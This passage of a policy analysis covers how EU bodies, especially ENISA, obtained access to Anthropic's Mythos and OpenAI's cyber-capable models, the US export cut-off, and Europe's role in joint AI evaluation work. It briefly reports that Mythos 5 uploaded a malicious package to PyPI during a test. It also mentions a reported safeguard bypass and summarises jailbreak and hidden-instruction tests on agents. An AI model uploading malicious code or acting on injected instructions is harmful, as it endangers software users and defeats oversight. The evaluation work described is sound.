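Bank regulators were among the first to worry. According to ActuIA's *Claude Mythos* (2026), American and British financial authorities received briefings on Mythos, while the European Central Bank had to warn euro-area banks without a comparable briefing. On 28 April Thomas Regnier, the Commission's digital affairs spokesman, confirmed the Commission still had no access to Glasswing. He said Anthropic was engaging in good faith and that cybersecurity concerns remained.

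In May, 30 members of the European Parliament from six political groups wrote to Henna Virkkunen asking for ENISA to get access. They warned that the EU's cybersecurity rules weren't ready for the new hacking tools, as reported in The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic declined an invitation to a parliamentary hearing on 6 May, citing short notice. Regnier then said that once the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect in August, the Commission would make sure it got access if needed.

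Some officials at the hearing thought the focus on one model was excessive. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, said that companies were already fixing their own weaknesses with less sophisticated models. Despina Spanou of the Commission urged governments to get on with basic security measures, LaCasse reports. They had a point, and Europeans also benefit when Microsoft or Google uses Mythos to fix software that Europeans run. But a government can't tell from those fixes how exposed its own systems are, or how dangerous the model would be if criminals got it.

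On 11 May Politico reported that the Commission was discussing access to a new OpenAI model that could find and exploit software flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the talks for OpenAI, had written to the Commission offering access. He said the company had also started contacting member states to help defend Europe's institutions, utilities and other important infrastructure.

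OpenAI's approach showed that a developer could deal with the EU and national governments at the same time. It also gave Anthropic a commercial reason to change its position, because OpenAI was presenting itself as the more cooperative supplier. There is no public account of what individual governments received from OpenAI.

### The offer to ENISA

Commission representatives travelled to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. Over the weekend of 30 and 31 May, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, which would make it the first EU agency with access (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)).

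The Next Web attributed the change to combined pressure from finance ministers, the European Central Bank and the Commission, which is plausible. Anthropic may also have made ENISA the offer partly because it was already preparing a wider expansion. On 2 June it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations to Glasswing, in more than 15 countries according to Netzwoche's *Anthropic öffnet Mythos für 150 weitere Organisationen* (2026).

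The two sides still had to agree on terms. A source close to the talks said a framework was needed for "secure access" on the European side, according to Pisonero Hernández in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*. Heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, citing the Financial Times, reported that negotiators were also discussing how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

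French critics concentrated on that second risk. The deputy Patricia Lemoine argued in a parliamentary question to the economy minister, *Mythos, l'ENISA et la souveraineté numérique*, that letting a company under American law scan sensitive infrastructure could reveal the country's vulnerabilities to that company. She asked whether France had a position in the ENISA talks and what its red lines were. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, had already told a French inquiry that Mythos should not scan the army's code because the resulting dependence would be almost impossible to reverse (The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*). Mensch has a commercial interest, since Mistral sells competing models, but the worry about dependence soon proved justified.

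These objections apply mainly to defensive use, where an agency runs the model on its own systems. An evaluator can use a simulated network that contains no state secrets. France could therefore have refused to run Mythos on military code and still asked for access to test the model.

Anthropic probably offered Mythos Preview at first, since that was the version in Glasswing at the time. Once the two sides had settled the terms, ENISA got Mythos 5 instead.

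### The American cut-off

On 9 June Anthropic released a restricted version of Mythos to the public, and German authorities warned that attackers could use it (Benzing 2026, *Anthropic veröffentlicht einen Teil von umstrittenem KI-Modell*). Three days later the US government ordered the company to shut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

*Anthropic désactive Fable 5 et Mythos 5 sur ordre de Washington* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the US government acted on national security grounds after someone found a possible way around the models' safeguards. The administration also cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse such models. The order covered all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees abroad. Anthropic objected publicly but complied by withdrawing both models from all users, including Americans.

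The order left some earlier access in place. *Malgré le blocage de Washington, Claude Mythos reste accessible à quelques privilégiés* (Imperatrice, 2026) reported on 19 June that a few chosen partners were still using Mythos Preview. ENISA couldn't benefit because its talks hadn't finished. An evaluator with a signed agreement for the older model might have continued its work.

On 26 June the US government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. A source put the number at more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, supported extensive safety testing but objected to the government choosing a company's customers. On 30 June the government lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 returned to general use, but Mythos 5 remained available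 only to approved American organisations.

The cut-off strengthened an argument French officials were already making. Strubel had told the National Assembly in April that a foreign government could use export controls as a "kill switch" for digital services, and that this risk was not theoretical. He added that nobody had an answer to a general loss of American or Chinese technology. After the order, Conseil de l'IA et du numérique's *Dependance Day ?* (2026) called the cut-off a tipping point for Europe that it would be unwise to play down. The council, an advisory body, proposed that Europe become more digitally autonomous while remaining open to others.

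The German government seems to have made no comparable public statement about the cut-off. It decided to create DE-AISI four days before the order, so the decision was a response to Mythos itself, not to the loss of access. DE-AISI would give Germany people who could test such a model, but it couldn't prevent another cut-off.

The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes AI tools of this kind as a game-changer for defenders, but only if they have reliable access. Testing depends on reliable access too. If Washington bans the export of a model, the Commission could in principle still demand that model under EU law, and Anthropic would then have to disobey one of them. It would probably obey Washington, because its offices, computers and staff are mostly in America.

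### ENISA starts testing

On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. He said the agency already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra (The New Indian Express, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). ENISA had previously received OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber (Newman, *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model*, 2026).

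ENISA appears to have gained access to OpenAI's model much faster than to Anthropic's. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and ENISA had access to it within about a week. ENISA waited 156 days from Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview to the confirmed testing of Mythos 5.

The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should. By September the company had been talking to the Commission for four months and had already supplied one model, so much of the paperwork was presumably done. It had also released GPT-6 Astra. If ENISA got the ordinary version with its safeguards on, it got little more than a paying customer could get. If OpenAI switched off the cyber safeguards, the access was far more valuable. Neither OpenAI nor the Commission has said which version ENISA got. Still, OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, made its offer without waiting for months of public pressure.

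The Next Web noted that neither the Commission nor Anthropic had said which configuration of the Mythos model ENISA was testing.

Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that the Commission's spokesman confirmed that ENISA also lacked Mythos 5.1, the newest version at the time. An unnamed insider said AISI hadn't received it either. Anthropic later reorganised Glasswing into three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.1 and future models, and said existing members would move to the "Specialized Access" tier. If ENISA is an ordinary member, it should now have 5.1, but neither side has confirmed this.

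The day before Regnier's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository, during a misconfigured test. ENISA was therefore starting work on a model that had already caused trouble outside its developer's test environment.

By early December ENISA had published no findings on Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra. AISI published its first results on Mythos Preview within a week of the announcement, but it had presumably started before then and has done such work for years. Three months isn't unreasonable for a new tester, and ENISA may have reported to the Commission in confidence. But the public and smaller member states have so far learned nothing from ENISA about how dangerous either model is.

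### A voluntary agreement, not an order under the AI Act

Press accounts differ on the legal basis for ENISA's access. The Next Web called it one of the first clear examples of the AI Act at work and said Article 55 lets regulators examine models. The same article also called the arrangement voluntary, a description the evidence strongly favours.

Article 55 only sets out providers' duties. The Commission's power to demand access to a model comes from Article 92, which it isn't known to have used. Anthropic also made its offer two months before the Commission could have enforced a demand.

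The Commission's statements also fit a voluntary deal. In June Regnier welcomed developments on "potential future access". In September he said that Anthropic had granted access after "constructive engagement", and he didn't cite the AI Act. The months of negotiation over terms would also be odd if the Commission had been using a legal power, since it could have set the terms itself.

Techzine reports that ENISA received its access through Glasswing, whose members may use Mythos only for defence. Under that rule, ENISA can probably run the model against a simulated network, because the aim is to learn how to defend real ones. It is less clear whether ENISA could give the results to the AI Office as evidence against Anthropic, and the full terms aren't public.

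The Act may still have helped indirectly. Regnier had openly warned Anthropic that the Commission would have enforcement powers from August, and ENISA got access less than six weeks after those powers took effect. Fable 5's general release also strengthened the Commission's legal position if, as Techzine describes it, Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5 with more restrictions. Anthropic could then no longer easily argue that the underlying model wasn't on the EU market.

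A company can refuse or limit voluntary access. Anthropic could give ENISA Mythos 5 but withhold 5.1, and it could presumably end the arrangement if it disliked how the agency used the model. The AI Office could legally demand 5.1 for evaluation, though the American cut-off shows why even a legal demand might fail.

### What national bodies obtained

The BSI made contact with Anthropic before any EU institution is known to have discussed Mythos with the company, but ENISA got the model first. What each body has publicly confirmed, or a named spokesman has confirmed for it, looks like this:

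| Body | From Anthropic | From OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| BSI | Talks with developers by 11 April, no model | Nothing confirmed |
| ANSSI | No access as of 30 April, nothing confirmed since | Nothing confirmed |
| INESIA | Nothing confirmed | Nothing confirmed |
| AI Office | Talks by early May, no model | An offer to the Commission in May |
| ENISA | Mythos 5 by 10 September | GPT-5.6-Cyber, then GPT-6 Astra by 10 September |

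Some agencies may have access that hasn't been reported. Anthropic hasn't named all the members of Glasswing, which also include NATO, and an agency might prefer not to disclose its tools. But the BSI was willing to discuss its talks in April, and Plattner has continued to criticise AI developers in public. In October she called the industry's voluntary commitments inadequate and asked for technical regulation to make clear who owns an AI system, on whose orders it acts and what it may do (Stuttgarter Zeitung's *BSI wirft KI-Anbietern laxen Umgang mit IT-Sicherheit vor*). If the BSI had tested Mythos and found something alarming, she would have had a strong reason to mention it.

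There is no public record of the BSI sharing what it learned from the developers with the AI Office or other national agencies. That information could have been useful in April, when the other seven agencies Politico had contacted reported no talks of their own. But it was the developers' own description of the model, and the BSI couldn't check it.

On this evidence, national bodies gave the EU no testing of Mythos that Brussels lacked, and the independent test results that Europeans relied on came from Britain. But national bodies didn't visibly undercut Brussels. Anthropic talked to the BSI first but offered the model to an EU agency, so the worry that a developer might favour a national agency over the Commission didn't come true.

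### Why did it take so long?

The Decoder argues that Europe had no counterpart able to work at Anthropic's technical level, whereas Britain had AISI. This accounts well for who tested Mythos Preview, but not for who joined Glasswing, because Apple and JPMorganChase joined to check their own software, not to evaluate a frontier model. ENISA could have joined in April on the same basis. The argument also doesn't explain why Anthropic changed its mind at the end of May, since the EU had not become a stronger tester since April.

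The lack of a secure facility better explains the delay over the summer. Both sides wanted safe arrangements, with good reason, since tests by Anthropic and AISI had gone wrong. But ENISA began its work before the Commission's planned secure testing platform was due, so that platform can't have been essential. Security concerns probably prolonged the negotiations without making access impossible.

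The number of European counterparts may have confused Anthropic, which faced the Commission, its AI Office, ENISA, Parliament and 27 governments. Its eventual choice of one EU agency is consistent with a preference for a single contact. But there is little direct evidence that having so many counterparts delayed the company, and OpenAI approached Brussels and member states at the same time. The United States had a similar problem within one government, with the NSA using the model, the Treasury negotiating for it and CISA left out.

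American policy clearly affected access from June onwards. The ban on all foreign use lasted 18 of the 156 days. For some time afterwards, Mythos 5 was open only to approved American organisations, which may account for much of the 72 days between the end of the ban and Regnier's announcement. The US government may have had some influence earlier, since Anthropic said the two had worked closely together before it expanded Glasswing, but no public order blocked access in April or May.

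The simplest explanation for those first 54 days or so is that Anthropic chose not to include the EU. It drew up the list of partners and repeatedly cited the danger of misuse as its reason for keeping the list short. That was a serious concern, and a company that gave such a model to 27 governments at once would have deserved criticism. But it doesn't explain why including one EU cybersecurity agency would have been riskier than including some 40 unnamed organisations. Europe's lack of a strong tester probably made the choice easier, because Anthropic lost little technical help by leaving the EU out.

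The handling of Mythos 5.1 suggests that building a European AISI would only partly solve the problem. AISI had tested two versions of Mythos Preview and published the results quickly, but reportedly didn't receive 5.1. If the insider was right, neither ENISA nor AISI could tell European governments in September whether the newest version was more dangerous than the one before.

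## Two European seats in the international network of AI institutes

Europeans relied on Britain's AISI for independent tests of Mythos. AISI and its foreign counterparts compare their methods in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Two of its ten members are from the EU: the European Commission, represented by the AI Office, and France, represented by INESIA. The other 26 EU member states have no seat of their own.

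### How the Network works

The members launched the Network in San Francisco on 21 November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Besides France and the Commission, they are Australia, Canada, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) describes them as technical organisations. It builds on the Seoul Statement of Intent, in which governments at the Seoul summit six months earlier pledged to cooperate on AI safety science.

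The United States was the network's first chair. *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024), from the American standards body ANSI, lists three starting topics: the risks of AI-generated content, tests of foundation models, and risk assessments for advanced systems.

In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and adopted the present name, which drops the word "safety". Britain became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the new name to the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. American politics probably mattered too. The US government had already removed "safety" from the name of its own institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). When NIST, CAISI's parent agency, describes the institute's work with the Network, it mentions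 promoting innovation, reflecting American values and countering authoritarian influence.

The narrower focus helps the EU because governments that disagree about whether to regulate AI can still agree on how many times to run a test and how to report the uncertainty.

The Network has no power over its members or over AI companies. It seems to work by consensus, since NIST writes of a "preliminary consensus" after San Diego and there is no public sign of formal votes. France's seat therefore gives Europe a second delegation in the discussion, which is worth less than a second vote would be.

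### Why France has its own seat

France became a founding member of the Network ten weeks before its government launched INESIA, so having a national institute doesn't explain its seat. LNE nevertheless wrote in February 2025 that France was joining the Network through INESIA's creation. The founding text admits "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so France could join before it had an institute.

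Signing the Seoul Statement wasn't enough to get a seat in the network. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that Germany and Italy had also signed it and were potential members. In September 2024, the US secretaries of commerce and state announced that Kenya would be the last member for the time being.

The organisers probably chose France over Germany because France was about to host the next AI summit, in February 2025, and the Network wanted to present its work there. They may also have worried about regional balance. If Germany and Italy had joined too, the EU would have had four of twelve seats, while Africa has only Kenya's.

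French officials were proud of the seat. In December 2024 the coordinator of France's AI strategy wrote in ActuIA that France was the only member state in the Network and "thus" the only one with an AI safety institute. INESIA didn't exist yet, and having the seat must have added to the pressure to set up an institute before the summit.

Germany now has its own institute, DE-AISI, but the Network still had the same ten members when it met in Seoul in 2026. If the Network admitted Germany, the EU side would have three seats, and Italy or Spain could reasonably ask why they had none.

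### Three joint tests

The Network has published three joint testing exercises. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, went through the reports and recorded what each member did. For the two European seats, the record looks like this:

| Exercise | Leaders | France | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | No role named | No role named |
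| Languages and hacking, February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Britain | Supplied a hacking benchmark; checked and analysed the French results | Commented on the hacking analysis |
| AI agents, July 2025 | Singapore, Britain | Supplied tasks; translated and checked the French ones; ran its own variation | Ran hacking tests and analysed the records |

The American, British and Singaporean institutes used the pilot to check whether three teams running the same test would get the same result. They gave Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B two public tests, one of school mathematics and one of reading comprehension, and the American team also tested it in 14 languages. The institutes knew that the tests were probably too easy to reveal much about the model.

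Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the institutes got different scores on the same tests. On the mathematics test, Singapore first measured 89.9%, against 94.8% for Britain and 96.4% for the United States. The teams then shared their code and logs and found that their software extracted the model's answers differently and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%. On the reading test, the scores ranged from 73.3 to 82.7 out of 100, largely because the American team had worked harder on its instructions to the model.

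Gaps like these could cause trouble in Europe. If INESIA and the AI Office each tested a model's hacking ability and one found a success rate ten points lower than the other's, the developer would quote the lower figure. Outsiders would see two European authorities disagreeing, even though the only difference might be a line in the instructions. The pilot also suggests a remedy, which is to compare code and logs before publishing.

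The second exercise tested whether models' safeguards still work in languages other than English. Members translated more than 6,000 prompts about five kinds of harm, including privacy violations and violent crime (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*). Singapore ran the prompts through two open-weight models in ten languages. A third model graded the answers, and people who knew each language checked the grades.

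Safeguards were generally weaker in other languages than in English, by no more than about 10–15%. They were weakest against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. The automatic grader disagreed with the human checkers on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese, according to Adan and colleagues.

One of the two models was France's Mistral Large. The results appear under the labels A and B, so readers can't tell how Mistral's model did. This keeps an exercise about methods from becoming a product ranking, and it probably made cooperation easier for France, but it also means a regulator can't use the results to assess either product.

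Britain led a separate strand on hacking, for which France supplied a benchmark it had developed internally. The AI Office's recorded role was small, and none of its staff are listed as contributors to the language report.

The third exercise tested AI agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps. Seah, Zheng and colleagues call it the largest that members had run (*International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). One strand looked at fraud and leaks of sensitive information. Two models each got 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email. Depending on the task, an agent passed by refusing a malicious request, ignoring a harmful instruction hidden in a file, or finishing an innocent task without doing damage.

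Model A passed about 46% of the time and Model B about 23%. In French, their pass rates were 51% and 35%. These rates are far below those in the second exercise, where the best categories reached about 99%, though the models and tasks were different.

A pass rate is hard to interpret here because it mixes caution with competence. An agent that can't work the tools fails an innocent task even though it has done nothing dangerous. Canada's team found the reverse problem in Farsi. The agents resisted hidden instructions better than in English, but the team suspected that the agents weren't able to follow those instructions. If so, the agents will become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language.

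French testers worked on this problem by revising the standard instructions for the grading model. Those instructions asked the model to identify the type of task, which the testers already knew, and then grade the result. The French testers removed the first step and added a question about whether the agent's tools had failed, which makes it easier to tell an agent that refuses a task from one that can't do it. They tried the new version on a model they hosted themselves, though only as a proof of concept. The contribution is small but useful, and France didn't need a developer's permission to make it.

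The AI Office worked on the other strand, the hacking tests. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) states that the Office ran them with two other members, Britain and Australia. The three teams gave two open-weight models a set of 40 professional-level challenges and another of 79, most of them easier. They ran each challenge ten times, then changed one setting at a time to see its effect.

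Most settings made little difference. Doubling the agents' token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes, and going from five attempts to ten hardly reduced the uncertainty. Faults in the virtual machines used for testing were a bigger concern. Agents ran into them on 13–40% of the tasks they failed, and testers who didn't read the logs could have mistaken some of these faults for a lack of ability.

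This is the best public evidence that the AI Office can run agent tests itself, and it dates from a year before the Office gained its enforcement powers. But the Office ran existing benchmarks on models that anyone could download. Adan and colleagues use it as their example of "execution without design", meaning running tests that others devised. France designed parts of two exercises and ran models in one. Adan and colleagues add that the reports may leave out some of what the smaller participants did, and that members may have agreed to specialise.

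France and the AI Office complemented each other, whether or not they planned to, but the second and third exercises covered only two of the EU's 24 official languages, English and French. The Office could have asked colleagues or national authorities to check answers in Polish or Greek, as Kenya's team did in Kiswahili. Automatic graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, so human checkers are probably most useful in languages with less training data.

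None of the three exercises involved an unreleased model, and Adan and colleagues found no later exercise by October 2026. The joint tests have therefore helped members learn how to test models, but they haven't produced a warning about any particular model.

### From open questions to shared guidance

In February 2026 AISI, as coordinator, published a statement of what members agreed on about automated evaluations and what they still had to work out. The statement came out of the San Diego meeting hosted by CAISI. According to NIST, the early consensus reflected much of CAISI's work, including its draft guidance on automated benchmarks. NIST expected the discussions to continue at the India AI Impact Summit that month.

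The most concrete results came later in the year, when members met in Seoul alongside a large machine-learning conference. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that they had completed their first guidance document, written mainly for outside evaluators. Its advice covers four things:

- deciding what a test is for before choosing a benchmark;
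- keeping settings and scoring comparable between evaluations;
- making repeated efforts to bring out what the model can do;
- keeping proper logs and looking for faults.

Most of this follows from problems in the joint tests. It isn't binding, but it could help the AI Office. A provider disputing one of the Office's evaluations would find it harder to call the method eccentric if testers from ten governments, including the American government, had recommended it.

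Three members also wrote papers on the open questions. Singapore's institute discussed how to test a whole AI system rather than the model alone. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but hold back details that would help attackers, such as data on biological weapons.

INESIA wrote about how to test AI when time, computing, access and expertise are short. It recommends first working out which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises starting with light tests and going deeper only if those find something. The subject suits an institute with no staff of its own, and the advice would also suit the AI Office. The risk is that a light test misses a problem and no deeper test follows.

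AISI lists no paper from the AI Office, so a foreign institute looking for a European view on these questions would find the French one. INESIA is entitled to publish its opinions, but the Office has a stronger reason to publish its own, because it will have to defend its test methods against companies' lawyers.

### Where France and the Commission differ

France and the EU have mostly signed the same texts at the summits. Both backed the Seoul Declaration in 2024 and signed the final declaration of the Paris summit in February 2025. About 60 countries signed the Paris text, but the United States and Britain refused, as the chair of a parliamentary hearing noted in the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2025).

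The most visible split at a summit put France and the EU on one side and their two strongest testing partners, Britain and the United States, on the other. The technical work continued. Five months later, Britain led the hacking strand of the July exercise, and the AI Office ran tests alongside it. The United States stayed out of that exercise but hosted the Network in December.

France and the Commission differ over regulation. Clara Chappaz, then the French AI minister, told the same hearing that France had always wanted the AI Act to regulate uses of AI and not the technology itself, and that the Act does this. Her description fits the rules on hiring software but poorly fits the rules on general-purpose models, which the AI Office enforces. Those rules apply to a model because of what it can do, whatever people use it for. Arnaud Le Gall, an opposition deputy, complained that Europe had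 weakened its requirements partly to please Mistral.

That is a disagreement about what the law should demand. There is no sign of a technical disagreement, in which INESIA examined the Commission's evidence about a model and reached a different conclusion. But the lack of one is weak reassurance, because the two have never published separate results from the same test.

#### France's G7 presidency

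France chaired the G7 in 2026, which gave it more influence over the agenda than the Commission had. The G7 digital ministers met in Paris on 29 May and adopted a declaration with four priorities: secure AI, openness and adoption by smaller firms, the sector's use of resources, and the protection of minors online.

The reported conflict at that meeting was with Washington. Agence Europe's *G7 agrees to protect minors online* attributes the weaker text on data centres' sustainability to American concerns, and CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that ministers acknowledged AI's energy use only in passing.

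The ministers also promised discussions, under the French presidency, with members of the Network and the OECD on making countries' frameworks for assessing AI risk easier to compare. This is delicate for the Commission because the EU's framework is law while many others are voluntary, and a common template could end up closer to the voluntary ones. But the Commission sits in both the G7 and the Network, so France couldn't easily agree to such a template without the Commission.

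A paper on AI agents that Inria, one of INESIA's four members, prepared for the G7's digital working group comes closest to a French position at odds with the Commission's (Inria, 2026). One of its nine recommendations is to review and adapt legal frameworks such as the AI Act to clarify the responsibilities of developers and users of agents. It also recommends national agentic AI products to reduce dependence on foreign suppliers.

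A French public body thus told a forum including the United States that EU law might need changing. The Commission might agree about agents, since it proposed the changes to the Act that the EU adopted in July. Inria consulted more than 80 people from all G7 countries, so the paper isn't simply a French government position.

France and the Commission were clearly aligned on cybersecurity. ANSSI led the G7's work, and the European Commission (2026) welcomed the resulting declaration. According to the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), Germany and Italy negotiated one of the main documents, a list of the minimum information that suppliers should give about the components of an AI system. Three national governments and the Commission therefore supported the same technical output.

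#### Access to models, and the Paris Call

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, days after the US government had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind joined a session on access to frontier models. The leaders agreed in principle to share data and impartial evaluations and to work towards common methods. Macron said he expected progress on wider access within weeks, and there were reports of an American-led "trusted partner" programme.

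A programme like that could divide Europe if the US government admitted governments one at a time. France might then get a model for its own agencies on terms that kept the results from EU institutions. There is no public sign of this so far, and ENISA is the only EU body known to have received a Mythos model.

In November Macron went further and sought promises from the companies themselves. The Élysée published the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed it and promised shutdown mechanisms, while CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked enforcement power.

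CeSIA has a point, since France can't enforce such promises under the AI Act's rules on models. The Call could help by giving the AI Office a public promise to question companies about. It could also let a company appear responsible in Paris while resisting the AI Office's questions.

It doesn't look like a purely French venture, though. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch foreign ministry issued the next day as a diplomatic statement, opens with the same text.

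### The case for two seats

Supporters of the present arrangement can argue as follows:

1. France brings experts, tests or contacts that the AI Office doesn't have.
2. Bringing them gives Europe more influence over the methods that the Network adopts.
3. France and the Commission want broadly the same methods.

If all of this is true, Europe gains from having both delegations.

France has contributed a hacking benchmark, tasks for agents and new grading instructions, none of which came from the AI Office. Its contacts may be worth more than the published work suggests, because foreign security services will often share secrets with another government but not with the Commission. However, the Network's public exercises haven't used secrets, so they provide no evidence of this.

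The claim about influence is much weaker. Singapore has one seat and a population of about six million, yet it led or co-led all three exercises. Its institute ran the main language tests on its own software and wrote the guides that other members followed. Neither European delegation led any part of an exercise. The most influential members of this Network are those that can build tests and run them for everyone else. A seat for Germany would therefore change little unless DE-AISI brought something like a working cyber range.

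No public record shows France and the Commission opposing each other over methods in the Network, but that may be because the Network has kept to subjects on which its members can agree.

### The case against

Critics start from different claims:

1. France and the Commission have different interests.
2. Because each has its own seat, a foreign government or company can choose which of them to deal with.
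3. Some will choose the one that asks less of them, and the EU will lose information or bargaining power.

The interests of the French government and the AI Office partly differ. The government wants Mistral to succeed and would like light rules on models, while the AI Office has to enforce the existing rules. The opportunity to choose is also real, but it doesn't depend much on the Network. France would still have its own diplomats, security agencies and contacts with AI companies if it gave up its seat.

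The claim that partners exploit the choice has the least support. Neither the joint tests nor the G7 record contains a case of a partner giving France something it had withheld from the Commission, and Anthropic offered Mythos to an EU agency. Such a deal might stay secret, so the lack of a known case doesn't rule one out. But critics would need at least one example to show that the risk they describe has already done damage.

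The stronger objection to having two seats is that they blur who speaks for Europe. The answer is clear on enforcement, because only the Commission can fine a provider of a general-purpose model, but it isn't clear at all on test methods. If INESIA recommended starting with light tests and the AI Office demanded a full evaluation, a developer could cite INESIA's recommendation in its defence. The Commission's lawyers would correctly reply that INESIA has no authority over the AI Act, but the argument would still take time.

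### What EU law requires of France

EU law limits what France can say in the network. Under the duty of "sincere cooperation" in Article 4(3) of the Treaty on European Union, the EU and its member states must help each other carry out tasks that follow from the treaties, and member states must avoid measures that could endanger the Union's objectives.

The EU's Court of Justice applied this duty to a similar situation in *Commission v Sweden* (2010). Sweden and the EU both belonged to a global treaty on long-lasting pollutants. In 2005 Sweden proposed adding the chemical PFOS to the treaty, although EU governments had agreed on a common strategy that left it out for the time being. The Court ruled that Sweden had broken its duty, even though it had its own seat and a respectable environmental reason.

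The case suggests that INESIA can publish a paper on evaluation methods when the EU has no agreed position on the subject. The Commission would have a much stronger complaint if France argued in the Network against a position that member states and the Commission had already agreed. Even then, the Network's guidance is not binding, whereas Sweden's proposal could have led to binding obligations for the EU.

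The duty is less useful for obtaining secret test results. Article 346 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a member state withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. France could invoke this article if the AI Office asked for a classified evaluation, though withholding an ordinary test by Inria or LNE would be harder to justify.

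### What the G7 suggests

The G7 has combined national and EU representation for longer. France, Germany and Italy are members, and the Commission has attended summits since 1977. Only the EU represents the other 24 member states. The EU takes part in the discussions but doesn't hold the rotating presidency. When a member state holds it, as in 2026, that state sets the agenda and the Commission attends as a participant.

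The arrangement has lasted for almost half a century, which suggests that shared representation can work. But extra seats achieve little when decisions need everyone's consent. The EU and its members had four of the eight places at the digital ministers' meeting in May, and American objections still weakened the text on data centres.

G7 members prepare summits through senior officials who negotiate for months and know each other's positions. The Network, by contrast, brings together technical staff, and INESIA has no director who could settle a French position with the AI Office in advance. There is no published arrangement for INESIA and the AI Office to prepare meetings together.

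As a simple first step, the AI Office could send the agenda to INESIA, DE-AISI and the AI Board before each meeting, collect comments, and agree with France on who will lead on which subject. The 26 governments without a seat would then have some say in what the Office argues on their behalf. Some of them could also offer to test models in their own languages. It would be easier to set this up now, with two delegations, than after Germany has asked for a third.

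## The Commission's plan for an EU evaluation capacity in 2027

On 7 July 2026, while ENISA was still waiting for a Mythos model, the Commission presented its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence (COM(2026) 577). It promised an "EU evaluation capacity", a body or consortium that would test advanced AI models independently of the companies that make them. Most leading independent evaluators are based outside the EU, so the Commission argued that Europe urgently needs some of that expertise at home.

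### Three projects that are easy to confuse

The plan contains three separate projects on access to advanced models and testing:

| Project | Purpose | Who leads it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU evaluation capacity | Test models for systemic risks and check whether developers' safeguards work | The Commission, through a call for applicants | 2027 |
| Blueprint for structured access | Advise developers on which European organisations should get restricted models, and how | The Commission with ENISA | End of 2026 |
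| Secure testing platform | Let public bodies and infrastructure operators try out AI for defence | ENISA and the Joint Research Centre | End of 2026 |

The AI Office would use the evaluation capacity to find out whether a model like Mythos would help a criminal attack a hospital. If the hospital wants to test whether the model can find flaws in its own software, the blueprint should help it get the model, and the platform would give it a safe place to try it.

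The capacity must cover hacking, and the Commission also wants it to give early warning of risks in biotechnology and other fields. It will test models, and developers can use the results to show that they are following the Code of Practice. It won't be able to certify that a model complies with the AI Act.

The Commission describes the capacity as a European option for outside evaluations. Under the code, developers select their own outside evaluators, and the plan gives the capacity no right to test anything. If Anthropic chose a British or American tester, the capacity could examine Anthropic's unreleased models only if the AI Office used its legal powers and appointed the capacity's staff as experts.

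The blueprint is also voluntary. It will set out criteria for different kinds of organisation, such as national authorities and power companies, and the security conditions they should meet. Developers would tell Europeans early about planned access programmes, and organisations that got access to a model would share what they learned. The Commission also wants a plan in case a developer or a foreign government withdraws access, as the US government did in June.

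Such a document could have shortened the summer's negotiations, because both sides would have started from agreed security terms. It wouldn't have forced Anthropic to include ENISA in April, though.

### Progress by December 2026

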